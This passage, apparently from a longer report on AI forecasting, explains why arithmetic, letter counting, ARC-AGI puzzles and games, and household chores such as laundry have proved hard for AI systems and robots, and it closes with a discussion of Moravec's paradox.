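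The network design also allows exact multiplication without written steps. After standard training, networks with two to twelve layers got less than 1 percent of four-digit multiplications right, according to the University of Chicago's *Why can’t powerful AIs learn basic multiplication?*. A two-layer network trained with a different method reached 99 percent, as Dataconomy's *Standard AI models fail simple math without specialized training* (2025) reports. In one network that had learned the task, the researchers could read off the running sums it stored, which they couldn't do after standard training.

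### What a calculator changes

A chatbot with tools can avoid most of these mistakes. The model writes a line of code containing 347 * 862, ordinary software runs it so that the chip multiplies the user's own numbers, and the result is added to the model's text as tokens. In the addition experiment, Gemini 2.5 Pro with code execution was the only system whose accuracy didn't drop significantly as the numbers got longer. Its remaining mistakes occurred when it didn't use the tool or copied the result incorrectly.

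People who expect language models to match calculators at arithmetic are therefore nearly right about systems with tools, but wrong about the network alone. A forecast about arithmetic needs to specify whether the model can use tools. It might be years before models can reliably multiply 50-digit numbers without tools, but they can already do it with a calculator.

A calculator also can't choose the right calculation. Herambourg, Siuda and Smietanska (2025) gave five AI systems 500 practical problems in areas such as finance and health, and the systems got between 45 and 63 percent right. Calculation mistakes made up 33 percent of the errors, rounding 35 percent, and other causes the remaining third or so. This suggests that exact multiplication would have fixed only some of the wrong answers, though the test came from a company that makes online calculators, used that company's software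 as the answer key, and covered models that are now a year old.

### The belief that creative work would come last

Because computers are good at calculation, people may expect them to be slow to master writing and art. Castelo and colleagues found a version of this belief among consumers, who wrongly thought algorithms lacked the abilities needed for subjective tasks. In a summary of the research, *Let the Machine Decide* (2019), they add that people often expect algorithms to be less effective where humans use intuition or emotion.

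This attitude may be weakening, or may never have applied everywhere. In *Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion*, Antoniou (2025) asked participants to judge answers to objective and subjective economic questions and found no systematic preference for human answers. But judging a finished answer is different from predicting what machines will be able to do. In 2016, AI researchers expected machines to write a school essay long before proving publishable theorems, so they didn't expect all writing to come last either.

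Ordinary writing and illustration came early. By the end of 2022, the public could use ChatGPT to write a passable poem and DALL-E 2 or Midjourney to turn a sentence into a picture. A few months later, GPT-4 was failing at four-digit multiplication. For language models, this was nearly the reverse of the order people would expect from their experience with calculators.

Language models make arithmetic mistakes partly because developers train them to predict the next token in billions of documents, which is direct practice at writing but only incidental practice at long multiplication. Arithmetic also leaves less room for deviation than writing does. A single wrong digit makes a product wrong, but a poem can continue in many acceptable ways, so an unexpected word rarely ruins it.

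Writing a poem can still require working toward a goal. Lindsey and colleagues studied how Claude completed a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". They found that "rabbit" and "habit" were already active as candidate rhymes before the second line began, although they had expected the model to choose its rhyme only on reaching the end of that line. Suppressing "rabbit" produced a line ending in "habit", and inserting "green" produced a sensible line that ended in "green" and no longer rhymed. They found planned words in only about half the poems they examined, possibly because their method missed some.

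The belief that machines would learn to do creative work last was wrong about everyday writing and pictures, but it could still prove right about the most ambitious work. A passable poem is a much lower standard than a bestselling novel, which AI hadn't written by June 2023.

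## Why were letter counting and simple visual puzzles hard for AI, and are they still?

Language models have failed at tasks that people find almost effortless. In 2024, leading chatbots often said that "strawberry" contains two r's instead of three. Models at the time also misjudged whether two circles overlapped, misread clocks, and solved only about one in twenty of the colored-grid puzzles in the ARC-AGI test. By late 2026, the best models could usually count letters correctly and solve most of the grid puzzles.

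### Counting letters

Before a language model receives any text, a program called the tokenizer cuts it into tokens and replaces each one with its number in a fixed list. OpenAI's tokenizer for GPT-4 cuts "strawberry" into three pieces:

| Piece | Number | r's in the piece |
|---|---|---|
| str | 496 | 1 |
| aw | 675 | 0 |
| berry | 15717 | 2 |

The network receives the numbers 496, 675 and 15717, and 15717 contains no information about the two r's in the piece it stands for. When the word follows a space, as it does in most sentences, the same tokenizer turns it into a single token.

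A model can still learn spelling indirectly, because its training text includes dictionaries, rhymes, typing errors and words spelled out with hyphens. In *Models In a Spelling Bee*, Itzhak and Levy (2022) recovered the exact spelling of up to a third of the vocabulary from the lists of numbers that represent tokens inside two older models. To answer a question about letters, a model therefore has to recall how the word is spelled, much as a person does after hearing it spoken.

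*Why Do Large Language Models (LLMs) Struggle to Count Letters?* (Fu et al., 2024) found that models could recognize which letters a word contained but not count them. Whether the word was common or rare made little difference. Repeated letters mattered most, and most of the models failed on words in which a letter appears more than twice, as r does in "strawberry". In a much larger test, *CharBench* (Uzan and Pinter, 2025), models averaged 43.6 and 32.3 percent accuracy on some tasks. How a word was split into tokens was only weakly related to counting mistakes, though long tokens made it harder for models to locate a letter within a word. Tokenization therefore explains why the task isn't trivial for a language model, but it doesn't fully explain the wrong counts.

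A model can get around both problems by spelling the word out first. When it writes "s, t, r, a, w, b, e, r, r, y", each letter normally becomes its own token, and the model can count the r's one at a time. Written steps help with arithmetic in the same way. Without them, a model can still miscount. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, the sociologist Kieran Healy posted a conversation in which it kept answering that "blueberry" has three b's. A model with tools can instead run a line of code that counts the letters.

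### Shapes and clocks

Many chatbots can also take in pictures. In a common design, a program cuts the picture into small square patches, and a network turns each patch into a list of numbers that the language model can use like a token. A picture of 224 by 224 pixels gives 196 patches of 16 by 16 pixels. Each patch contains 768 color values, so a list of 768 numbers could preserve them all.

The program may also lose detail by shrinking a large picture before cutting it up, which can close a narrow gap between two lines. Developers train many image networks to match pictures with captions. Captions rarely mention whether two circles touch, so this training favors recognizing a bicycle over noticing such details.

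*Vision language models are blind* (Rahmanzadehgervi, Bolton and colleagues, 2024) tested four leading models on seven simple visual tasks, including counting how often two lines cross and naming the circled letter in a word. The models averaged about 58 percent, and the best, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored about 78 percent. The researchers expected people to score 100 percent. The models were nearly perfect when the shapes were farther apart. The title overstates the problem, though, because the researchers also found that the image networks' output contained enough information to solve the tasks, but the language models failed to use it.

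Reading an analog clock requires several such judgments in a row. At 3:40 the hour hand is 110 degrees from the top and the minute hand is at 240 degrees, so a reader who mixes up the hands will answer about 8:18. Safar's *ClockBench* (2025) found that people read 89.1 percent of its clocks correctly, while the best of 11 models read 13.3 percent correctly. Stanford University's 2026 AI Index put a leading model at about 50 percent and people at about 90 percent. The gap was still large, but the models had improved a great deal in well under a year, and the figure predates the release of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in September 2026.

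### The first two ARC-AGI tests

The AI researcher François Chollet introduced ARC-AGI in 2019 to measure how well a system copes with puzzles unlike any it has seen. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of colored grids. One unstated rule turns the first grid of every pair into the second, for example by filling in each enclosed shape. The solver has to find the rule and apply it to a new grid. The rules draw only on basic ideas such as objects, symmetry, and inside and outside. People take about 30 seconds per puzzle on average, according to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) by the ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded and which now runs the tests.

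Language models made almost no progress on the visual puzzles for years. In a statement quoted by Willison (2024), Chollet said GPT-3 scored 0 percent in 2020 and GPT-4o scored 5 percent in 2024. Specialized programs did better. The winner of a 2020 contest solved about 20 percent by searching through combinations of hand-written operations, and a 2024 entry reached 53.5 percent with a network that kept training during the test.

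In December 2024, OpenAI's o3, a model trained to reason at length before answering, scored 75.7 percent within the test's $10,000 computing limit. With 172 times as much computation it scored 87.5 percent. OpenAI had trained o3 on the public practice puzzles, but the scored ones were private. Chollet wrote that "all intuition about AI capabilities will need to get updated for o3".

The foundation was already preparing a successor, ARC-AGI-2, which *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) said would be "verified easy for humans, harder for AI". It came out in March 2025 with the same kind of grids but rules that took more steps to work out. The winner of that year's contest, which limited how much computing power entrants could use, scored 24 percent. But a year after the release, The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* described both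 versions as effectively saturated, meaning scores were too high for the tests to be of much further use. The contest entrants caught up later in 2026. Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026) reports a winning score of 91.25 percent. Frieder's *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (2026) describes another entry that scored 87.22 percent on the public leaderboard, running an open-source model on four graphics chips with a twelve-hour limit.

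Version 2 was harder for people than its description suggests. They needed about 300 seconds per puzzle, ten times as long as for version 1. The foundation's leaderboard lists people at 100 percent, but a post on the forum LessWrong, *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed*, argues from the foundation's technical paper that the figure should be about 53 percent. The post adds that this may understate what people can do, because testers had a fixed 90 minutes and so earned more by skipping hard puzzles than by persisting with them.

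The models' scores may also overstate their ability. A developer can have a model invent millions of similar puzzles, solve them, check the solutions automatically and train on the results. *ARC-AGI-3* suggests that something like this happened with versions 1 and 2, intentionally or not. In one test, the foundation gave Google's Gemini 3 grids of plain numbers without naming the benchmark or saying which color each number stood for. The model's reasoning still referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, the colors ARC-AGI uses for those numbers. This is good evidence that Gemini had trained on ARC-AGI material, but it doesn't show how much that training raised its score.

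### Games without instructions

Version 3, released in March 2026, replaced the puzzles with 135 small games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 colored cells and can press a few keys or click on a cell. Nobody explains what the keys do or how to win, so the player has to find out by experimenting. Each game has several levels, and later levels combine ideas from earlier ones. The four leading models the foundation tested at release scored between 0.1 and 0.5 percent.

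These figures are not the share of games won. The score for each level depends on how many actions the system took (a) compared with a human baseline (h):

level score = (h/a)², with a maximum of 1.15

If the baseline is 10 actions, a system that needs 20 scores 25 percent and one that needs 100 scores 1 percent. Later levels count for more, so in a game with five levels, the weights rise from 1 to 5 and add up to 15. A system that finishes only the first three levels, with twice the baseline number of actions on each, scores (1 + 2 + 3)/15 × 0.25, or 10 percent. The overall score is the average across games, with each game capped at 100 percent.

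ARC Prize originally used the second-best of about ten first-time players as the baseline for each level. It later switched to the median player among those who completed the level. *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains that under the old baseline, one lucky early choice could set an unfair standard. This change and a higher maximum score for each level raised scores by only about half a percentage point.

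momom2, in *momom2's Shortform*, objects that these rules guarantee high scores for people and low ones for machines. The objection is right about the human side. The foundation describes the games as "100% solvable by humans", but it accepted any game that at least two people had completed. Its data on the 25 public games, which are easier than the private ones, show that people completed every level in 145 of 342 attempts, or 42 percent. All ten people who tried one of the games completed it, while another defeated 12 of 14. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester would score 48 percent on the public games, not 100.

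The objection is weaker for the machines' scores. The foundation stops a system once it has used five times the baseline number of actions on a level, when completing the level would earn (1/5)², or 4 percent. A model that completed every level before the cutoff would therefore score at least 4 percent overall. Scores below 1 percent mean that the models failed to complete most of the levels in time, so the squared penalty can't have been the main cause of the low scores.

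For *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize reviewed 160 recordings of the two models, which had scored 0.43 and 0.18 percent. The models often noticed what a key did but didn't work out why it mattered. They also mistook the games for familiar ones such as Tetris or Breakout. In one game, Opus 4.7 finished the first level in 37 actions while acting on the false theory that clicking teleported its character. It kept that theory for the second level and got stuck.

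### Keeping the reasoning between moves

Some of the failures came from the test's software. A model plays through a program, often called a harness, that shows it each new screen and passes its moves to the game. OpenAI found that the foundation's standard harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every action but kept its past moves and brief notes. Once this record passed 175,000 characters, the harness dropped the oldest moves too.

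In July 2026, OpenAI ran the model with two settings from its own products. One kept the model's reasoning, and the other summarized old material instead of deleting it. The model's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent, and it generated a sixth as much text. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet accepted such settings as fair if they are available to all customers and were not developed for this test.

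The foundation then tested GPT-6 Astra both ways on a private set of 55 games. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the scores for each level of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model thinks before it acts:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Reasoning kept |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
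| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

When its reasoning was kept between moves, Astra did almost equally well at every reasoning setting. Under the standard harness, its score varied widely with the amount of thinking. This suggests that Astra could work out nearly all the games but had to redo much of the work after each move under the standard harness. With that harness, the low setting did worse than no reasoning, perhaps because a model that can't reason privately puts more of its thinking into its visible reply, which the harness carries forward.

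*Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) attributes the 99.9 percent score to the setup. The setup clearly accounts for the last 37 points, but not for the rest. GPT-5.6 Sol had the same two advantages and scored only 38.3 percent on easier games, while Astra scored higher on harder games without them. Faisal reports that by December, Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 81.2 percent with the standard harness. By then, GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 70.3 percent with that harness and 100 percent with its reasoning kept.

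A harness designed for the games, however, can contain its designers' own ideas about how to play. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, had models write each game's rules as a program, check the program against what had happened so far, and plan with it. Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 together reached about 99 percent on the public games. At the time, the best score the foundation had verified on the private games was 7.78 percent. Zeng and colleagues used the stronger model to replay games that had gone badly and kept the better score, which raised the result somewhat.

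Specialized harnesses don't always work on new games. A harness that researchers at Duke University built around three of the games raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0 to 97.1 percent on a variant of a fourth, but left it at 0 on a fifth. People also found the fifth game harder, with 2 of 14 completing it, compared with 6 of 12 for the fourth.

In July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol's official score of 7.8 percent could have misled a forecaster who took it as a measure of how far AI was from learning unfamiliar games. OpenAI removed much of the shortfall by changing two settings, without further training. Forecasters therefore need to specify which setup counts on a test like this, just as they need to specify whether a model may use a calculator when they forecast its performance in arithmetic.

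### Too early, then too late

Eight months after AI first reached gold-medal scores in olympiad mathematics, leading models still scored below 1 percent on games that untrained people, when they succeeded, typically completed in about eight minutes. A forecaster who relied on human difficulty would have expected machines to master letter counting and simple visual puzzles long before olympiad mathematics. That forecast fails because these tasks are easy for people for reasons that didn't apply to the models. Readers see the letters of a word directly, whereas the language models had to recall them. Players remember what they were thinking a moment ago, but the standard harness deleted the models' earlier reasoning.

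These examples can't show how often tasks that are easy for people are hard for machines, though. The foundation looks for tasks that people can do and AI can't, and "strawberry" became famous because chatbots got it wrong. There is little reason to build a benchmark from the many easy tasks that models already do well, such as naming the animal in a photograph.

The opposite mistake is to assume that a task will stay hard because models have failed at it so far. The LessWrong post on version 2 admits that its author hadn't thought a score of 85 percent possible, yet it predicted that no system would ever pass 95 percent. In the summer of 2026, before Astra's results came out on September 3, The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* called GPT-5.6's score of 7.8 percent on version 3 "scandalous" for a system that could refute a mathematical conjecture.

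The foundation made a similar mistake about its own test. Before the launch, it expected that even a system that could finish the games would need many more actions than a person, because it would have to explore more. With its reasoning kept, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 percent of levels, and 51.7 percent fewer on average. The foundation now describes a nearly all-or-nothing pattern, in which a leading model usually plays a game about as efficiently as people do once it has worked out the rules.

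Counting actions leaves out the cost of the thinking between them. Astra's 99.9 percent run cost $18,817, or about $340 per game. The foundation paid its human testers about $13 for each game they attempted, plus $5 for each one they completed. Measured by cost, the games were still much harder for the machine than for people.

Version 1 of ARC-AGI stayed difficult for language models for about five years, version 2 for about one, and version 3 for less than six months. The foundation plans to release a fourth version in early 2027, with tasks that require new ideas. Three versions are too few to predict how long the fourth will stay difficult, especially since the foundation chooses each new kind of task because it is difficult for current models.

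Astra's success is also weak evidence about less orderly tasks. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) called the system impressive but expected it to have many problems with open-ended tasks in the real world. The foundation likewise warned that its games are much simpler than the real world. In the games, the same action in the same situation always has the same result, and nothing moves while the player is thinking.

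## Why did household chores take robots longer than experts expected?

Laundry is much less orderly than the ARC-AGI-3 games, since a shirt lands differently every time and keeps moving after the robot lets go. Researchers in AI Impacts' 2016 survey nevertheless gave a 50% chance that a robot would match a store employee at folding clothes by about 2022. *Humanoid robots can sprint and box* (The Conversation, 2026) reports that in October 2026 no robot could yet reliably do the whole laundry, from carrying the basket to the washing machine through folding and ironing the clothes.

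Robots have mastered some physical tasks without a long delay. One has run a half marathon faster than any person, and others have folded towels for paying customers.

### What folding a shirt requires

To fold laundry, a robot first has to work out what it is looking at, which may be a shirt turned inside out with one sleeve under a towel. Knowable Magazine's *Need laundry folded?* explains that developers often train robots on images of clothes lying flat, with every feature in view, so each new heap is a new problem. In *Benjie's Humanoid Olympic Games*, the roboticist Benjie Holson compares a towel, which can bunch up in countless ways, with a wooden block, which can only lie on one of its six sides.

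Next the robot has to grip the object. A factory can fit a robot with a gripper made for one size of bolt, but cloth changes shape whenever it moves. *Helix Learns to Fold Laundry*, from the California humanoid robot maker Figure, notes that a towel has no single correct place to hold it. If one finger slips slightly, the towel can bunch up or fall.

The robot must also predict how the rest of the shirt will move when it lifts one corner. That depends on the fabric's weight and stretch, which people can often judge by looking. Engineers can simulate cloth as small weights joined by springs, but real clothing is more complicated. ClothesNet, a collection of 4,400 simulated garments, is one attempt to narrow the gap between simulated and real clothing.

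Even good predictions are sometimes wrong, so the robot has to correct itself partway through. Many systems can't, because they plan the whole movement in advance. A 2024 experiment compared this method with AdaFold, a program that keeps checking the cloth and adjusting the fold. The task was to fold a rectangular cloth in half. The score was the area where the two halves overlapped, divided by the total area they covered, so a perfect fold would score 1. Planning in advance scored 0.41 and AdaFold scored 0.83.

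Suppose that the upper half landed flat but off to one side by a fraction x of its length. Then

score = (1 − x)/(1 + x)

On that assumption, the fixed method missed by 42 percent of the length and AdaFold by 9 percent. AdaFold's result would be good enough in most homes, but a rectangular cloth is about the easiest piece of laundry to fold.

Folding is harder when the robot has never handled the garment before. Roboticists call it transfer when a robot succeeds with objects or in places that were not in its training data. Michigan Public (2022) reported an early example, SpeedFolding, a two-armed system that folded 30 to 40 crumpled garments an hour with a 93 percent success rate, including garments that were new to it. Earlier systems had managed three to six an hour. SpeedFolding would still have needed 45 minutes to an hour for a load of 30 garments, while one dry-cleaning company estimates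 that a person folds an average load in about 20 minutes.

### Touch, data and transfer

People feel a sleeve slipping and tighten their grip without thinking, but most robots have had little or no sense of touch. In September 2025, Holson listed this among four general limits of robots at the time. The others were that they couldn't feel forces at the wrist, could do little with their fingers except open and close them, and were accurate only to about one to three centimeters.

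Folding towels and T-shirts requires none of these abilities. A robot can pinch the cloth, pull, let go, and check its grip with a camera. An error of a centimeter doesn't matter much. Holson therefore warned against concluding from videos of robots folding laundry that the same methods would soon work for every chore.

The shortage of data affects every step. Most of these robots learn from demonstrations. A person steers the robot by remote control through an action lasting 10 to 30 seconds and repeats it hundreds of times. Developers then train a neural network to imitate the recordings. Language models, by contrast, could start from text that people had already written. *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025), by Physical Intelligence, a San Francisco company that develops AI models for robots, notes that nobody posts instructions on how to move an arm while scrubbing a pan,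 since everyone already knows how and nobody can put it into words.

Transfer also depends on data, because a network trained in only one kitchen can't learn which of that kitchen's features matter. Physical Intelligence's *π0.5* (2025) calls transfer the biggest challenge in robotics, ahead of agility and dexterity.

### Epoch AI's assessment in early 2026

In February 2026, Epoch AI's *Where autonomy works* placed 14 robot tasks in five categories, from early research to commercial use. It rated each task by the best robot that works without human control. The table shows seven of the tasks.

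| Task | Category | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Cook simple meals | Early research stage | Robots have made a sandwich and an omelet, but no pasta or salad |
| Assemble IKEA furniture | Early research stage | One robot positions planks while a person does the screwing |
| Clean a kitchen | Significant limits in lab | Robots load dishwashers and wipe counters, but none does the whole job |
| Fold basic laundry | Validated in lab | 95% success on T-shirts and shorts, 75% on jeans |
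| Tidy a bedroom | Validated in lab | Works in unfamiliar homes, but often not on the first try |
| Deliver food | Pilot deployment | Real deliveries in small zones of a few cities |
| Pick warehouse items | Production deployment | Over 99% reliability |

"Validated in lab" means robots can do most of the task fairly reliably under controlled conditions. A robot with a 95 percent success rate on T-shirts has only about a one-in-three chance of getting through 20 of them without a failure. It would fail more often on jeans, about five times in 20 pairs.

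Robots did better with flat, identical items. A robot from the California company DYNA Robotics folded more than 850 napkins in 24 hours with a success rate of 99.4 percent and no human help. Epoch AI puts its speed at roughly 60 percent of a person's. That seems high, because the robot took about 100 seconds per napkin, so a person would need a full minute for each, though the fold may have been elaborate. DYNA's robots also folded more than 200,000 towels for ten commercial clients in three months, and 99 percent were good enough to accept.

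Most other household robots were between two and ten times slower than people. Robots from Figure and Physical Intelligence took about five times as long as a person to fold towels. Jeans took at least ten times as long, and an inside-out T-shirt about twenty. Because a robot can work while its owner is out, Epoch AI considers the main obstacle to be transfer to unfamiliar homes and objects rather than speed. Physical Intelligence's robots had folded 50 unfamiliar items in a new home and tidied bedrooms they had never seen, but almost nobody had tested transfer on other household tasks.

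Cooking's low rating is partly due to how Epoch AI defined the task. A robot had to make a sandwich, a pasta dish and a salad, and then learn similar recipes from fewer than ten demonstrations. No robot had attempted the learning requirement. A less demanding definition might have moved cooking up a category, but robots still wouldn't have been ready to cook in most homes. In the best demonstrations, a person had already peeled and cut the ingredients. Delays also matter more in cooking than in some other chores, because a robot can pick up a sock it has dropped but can't reverse overcooking.

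### The position in late 2026

*Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (Salvador, 2026) reports that Figure's Helix 2.5 model completed 56 percent of its trials in 30 unfamiliar homes. The robots had to tidy living rooms, fold towels and make beds, and only fully completed tasks counted as successes. A version trained without Figure's recordings of human behavior completed 9 percent. Figure ran the test itself, but a sixfold difference is good evidence that missing data had limited the robots' performance. To collect more data, the company plans to spend a billion dollars over a year paying people to film themselves doing chores, according to *Figure's Billion-Dollar Physical AI Bet Delivered A 6X Jump* (Koetsier, 2026).

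Demonstrations can make household robots look more capable than they are. In Figure's *Helix-02 Bedroom Tidy*, two humanoids hang up clothes, take out the trash and make a bed together in under two minutes. A forecaster who saw only that video might think robots had mastered making beds.

A skill can also carry over from one robot to another. MoveTheNeedle.news' *Physical Intelligence* (2026) reports that Physical Intelligence's π0.7 model learned to fold clothes on small, hobby-grade arms and then folded them with two industrial arms, although its training included no examples of folding on the industrial arms. Transferring a skill this way is harder than copying a program between computers because robots' bodies differ. According to The Conversation, a fixed arm can reach across a table without any risk of falling, while a humanoid may have to shift its hips and feet.

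For most uses, though, developers still train a robot on the job it will do. Physical Intelligence's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) explains that when the company opened its latest models to other companies in October, customers had to upload data from their own tasks and train the model further.

Households can buy robots, but the robots have limitations. *Forget the LG CLOiD* (Morgan, 2026) reported that Weave Robotics was taking pre-orders in July for its Isaac 1 at $8,000. The company's earlier, stationary model needed 30 to 90 minutes to fold laundry, according to Electronics360's *US company launches laundry-folding home robot with monthly subscription* (2026). DeGeurin notes that another home robot, NEO, attempts chores while a person wearing a virtual reality headset controls it remotely.

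Businesses have made more use of the technology. ABC News' *Meet Taku* (2026) reports DYNA's claim that hotels, restaurants and laundromats already use it. A commercial laundry can give a robot the same white towels in the same place all day, so the robot rarely needs to transfer its skills to new objects or places.

### Why running came before cooking

On April 19, 2026, a humanoid called Lightning, made by the phone company Honor, finished a half marathon in Beijing in 50 minutes and 26 seconds. The human record is about 57 minutes, and the fastest robot of 2025 took 2 hours and 40 minutes, according to the Associated Press article *Humanoid robot wins Beijing half-marathon, defeating the human world record* (2026). Another Honor robot finished in 48 minutes and 19 seconds, but a person steered it remotely, and the scoring rules favored robots that steered themselves.

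Scientific American's *A robot ran a half marathon faster than a human* (2026) reports that only 38 percent of the entries ran autonomously. The robots ran on a separate course that their teams had mapped and rehearsed, and support crews followed them. The robot Lightning crashed into a barricade and fell, and its handlers had to stand it up again. Scientific American's *The humanoid robot 'Olympics' is as ridiculous as it is impressive* reports that four months later, two humanoids ran 100 meters faster than Usain Bolt and then hit a padded wall.

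A runner can make small errors and still win, because the next step can make up for a foot that lands slightly off, and the road doesn't change shape in response. Epoch AI makes the same point about navigation, noting that a robot can be 10 centimeters off course when crossing a room but not when reaching for a glass. The robot must also grip the glass firmly enough to keep it from slipping, but not so hard that it breaks.

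Running is also easier to practice. A program can simulate a body, hard ground and gravity quite accurately, so a virtual robot can fall over millions of times without damage. Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* reports that the company trained its balance and movement controller entirely in simulation, in more than 200,000 environments at once, and then used it directly on real robots. The engineers randomly varied the simulated conditions so that the controller would also work in real ones. Simulated cloth isn't yet accurate enough to replace real practice to the same degree, so a shortage of data has affected balance much less than laundry.

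The remaining obstacles to running were mostly mechanical. Motors overheat over long distances, for example, and Honor solved that with liquid cooling. Alan Fern of Oregon State University, who helped build a two-legged robot that ran 5 kilometers outdoors in 2021, attributed the results of the Beijing race to engineering and investment rather than a scientific advance. More than 100 teams entered, up from about 20 the year before. Yanran Ding, a roboticist at the University of Michigan, said that people wrongly assume that outrunning a human is harder than folding laundry. The respondents to the 2016 survey seem to have made the same assumption.

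How hard a task is for a robot depends on how much the task varies as well as how precise the robot has to be. Running is easy for robots only in some settings. Fern would have been more impressed by a robot that found its way through a crowded market it had never seen, which none of the Beijing entrants attempted. Handling objects is also easier in some settings than others. Amazon's Vulcan arm picks up everything from books to bags of candy at close to human speed, but it works in an area closed to people and calls for help when it gets stuck. Cooking in a stranger's kitchen is hard because it involves a lot of variation and also requires precision.

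### Holson's tests

Newsday (2025) quoted a roboticist who thought household robots were more than ten years away, and another roboticist, Holson, thought they were at least 15 years away. In September 2025, Holson set 15 household tests and filmed himself doing each one in a silver bodysuit. To pass a test, a robot had to complete it autonomously in no more than ten times Holson's time, as shown in one uncut video.

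He expected robots to pass the easiest tests within two months and to take a year or more to pass the hardest. They passed nearly all of them within three months. The table lists the first company to report passing each test.

| Event | Bronze | Silver | Gold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doors | Push door with round knob: IHMC Robotics | Self-closing push door: none | Self-closing pull door: Physical Intelligence |
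| Laundry | Fold inside-out T-shirt: Physical Intelligence | Turn sock inside out: Physical Intelligence | Hang up dress shirt: none |
| Tools | Clean window: Physical Intelligence | Make peanut butter sandwich: Physical Intelligence | Use key: Physical Intelligence, under easier conditions |
| Fingertips | Roll matched socks: Sunday Robotics | Use dog-waste bag: Physical Intelligence | Peel orange by hand: Xingdong Era |
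| Wet tasks | Wipe counter: Physical Intelligence | Clean its own gripper: Physical Intelligence | Wash greasy pan: Physical Intelligence |

Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots* credits Physical Intelligence with 11 of the 15 tasks. The company itself reports ten, plus an orange that its robot peeled with a metal tool, which was against the rules. In April 2026 a Chinese company, Xingdong Era, reported that its robot had peeled an orange without tools, according to gmt8press' *The Star Moving Era won the first place in the Benjie's Olympics* (2026).

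The two empty places in the table have different causes. Physical Intelligence's robot couldn't do the shirt test because its gripper was too wide to fit inside a sleeve. The silver-medal door test was supposed to be easier than the gold-medal one, which a robot had already passed, so probably nobody had bothered to claim the silver medal.

Physical Intelligence's robots completed these tasks only 52 percent of the time on average, and got 72 percent of the way through. At that rate, a team that films five attempts has a 97 percent chance of at least one success, which was enough for a medal, but a household would see the robot fail about half the time. Still, the company needed less than nine hours of new data for most of the tasks, because its model had already trained on many others. An ordinary vision and language model without that earlier training completed none of the tasks when given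 the same data.

Holson made almost the reverse of the mistake in the 2016 survey, which was to assume that chores were easy for machines because they are easy for people. He knew the robots' weaknesses and picked tasks that seemed to require fixing them. He thought spreading peanut butter and turning a key would need a sense of force. Physical Intelligence's robots had no such sense, but cameras on their wrists showed the rubber fingers bending and the knife pressing into the bread, and with enough demonstrations the network learned to judge force by sight.

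Holson now thinks useful home robots are at least six years away instead of 15. He remains cautious because a robot that can turn one sock inside out might fail with a different sock, table or lamp, and each step toward handling such changes seems to take about ten times as much data. He also points to the self-driving company Waymo, which had cars on the road in 2009 but couldn't sell him a ride until 2024. Figure's robots succeeded in 56 percent of trials in unfamiliar homes, which suggests that household robots may get from early trials to customers faster than Waymo did, but they still failed nearly half the time.

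Holson has since set a harder round of tasks in *Benjie's Humanoid Olympics*, including frying an egg, taking the trash to the curb, putting a cover on a duvet, and turning to page 67 of a paperback while holding it. He suspects the paperback task isn't very difficult for a robot, but says he trusts his guesses less than he used to.

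## Is there a rule that says which tasks machines find hard?

The researchers in the 2016 survey expected laundry robots too early, while robots could use a key and turn a sock inside out sooner than Holson expected. A rule about which tasks are hard for machines would have helped in both cases. The best-known candidate is Moravec's paradox, along with his evolutionary explanation for it.

### Moravec's explanation

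Animals have depended on seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, so natural selection has had a long time to improve both. Abstract thought is perhaps less than 100,000 years old. Moravec therefore thinks that people are not very good at it in an absolute sense, and that this was not apparent until there were computers to compare them with. So a machine can match people at chess without playing especially well in absolute terms, but to match them at seeing it has to equal a skill that evolution has refined far more.

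*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) restates the argument by treating humans as one specialized animal among many. Humans can't echolocate, and on this view they are also bad at chess, since even the grandmaster Magnus Carlsen plays well only by human standards.

Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, used the explanation to rank human abilities by how soon computers would match them. He described the abilities as a landscape and the progress of computers as water rising over it. Arithmetic and rote memorization lay in the lowlands, chess and theorem proving in the foothills, and locomotion, hand-eye coordination and social interaction on the highest peaks.

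Moravec's order was right about arithmetic, chess and hand-eye coordination, but less accurate about theorem proving and social interaction. A program did settle a sixty-year-old conjecture in algebra in 1996, but AI didn't prove research theorems routinely until 2026. By then, chatbots had been conversing fluently for more than three years. Moravec had expected machines to discuss any subject as intelligently as a person only once they had mastered the hardest human skills.

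Moravec was more accurate about the order in which machines would master tasks than about the dates. In 1991 he expected the robots of 2000 to 2010 to clean bathrooms, tune up cars and cook gourmet meals from fresh ingredients. By early 2026, the best cooking robots had made a sandwich and an omelet. Moravec knew better than almost anyone that physical tasks are hard for machines, but he couldn't tell from that how many years they would take.

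### Erdil's version

Erdil thinks the age of a skill isn't enough to explain its difficulty for machines. Basic communication is ancient, yet computers exchange information far faster than people do. He adds a second condition, that getting better at the skill must have helped an animal survive and reproduce. Communication didn't meet that condition for most of its history, because an animal gains little from communicating well with others that can't.

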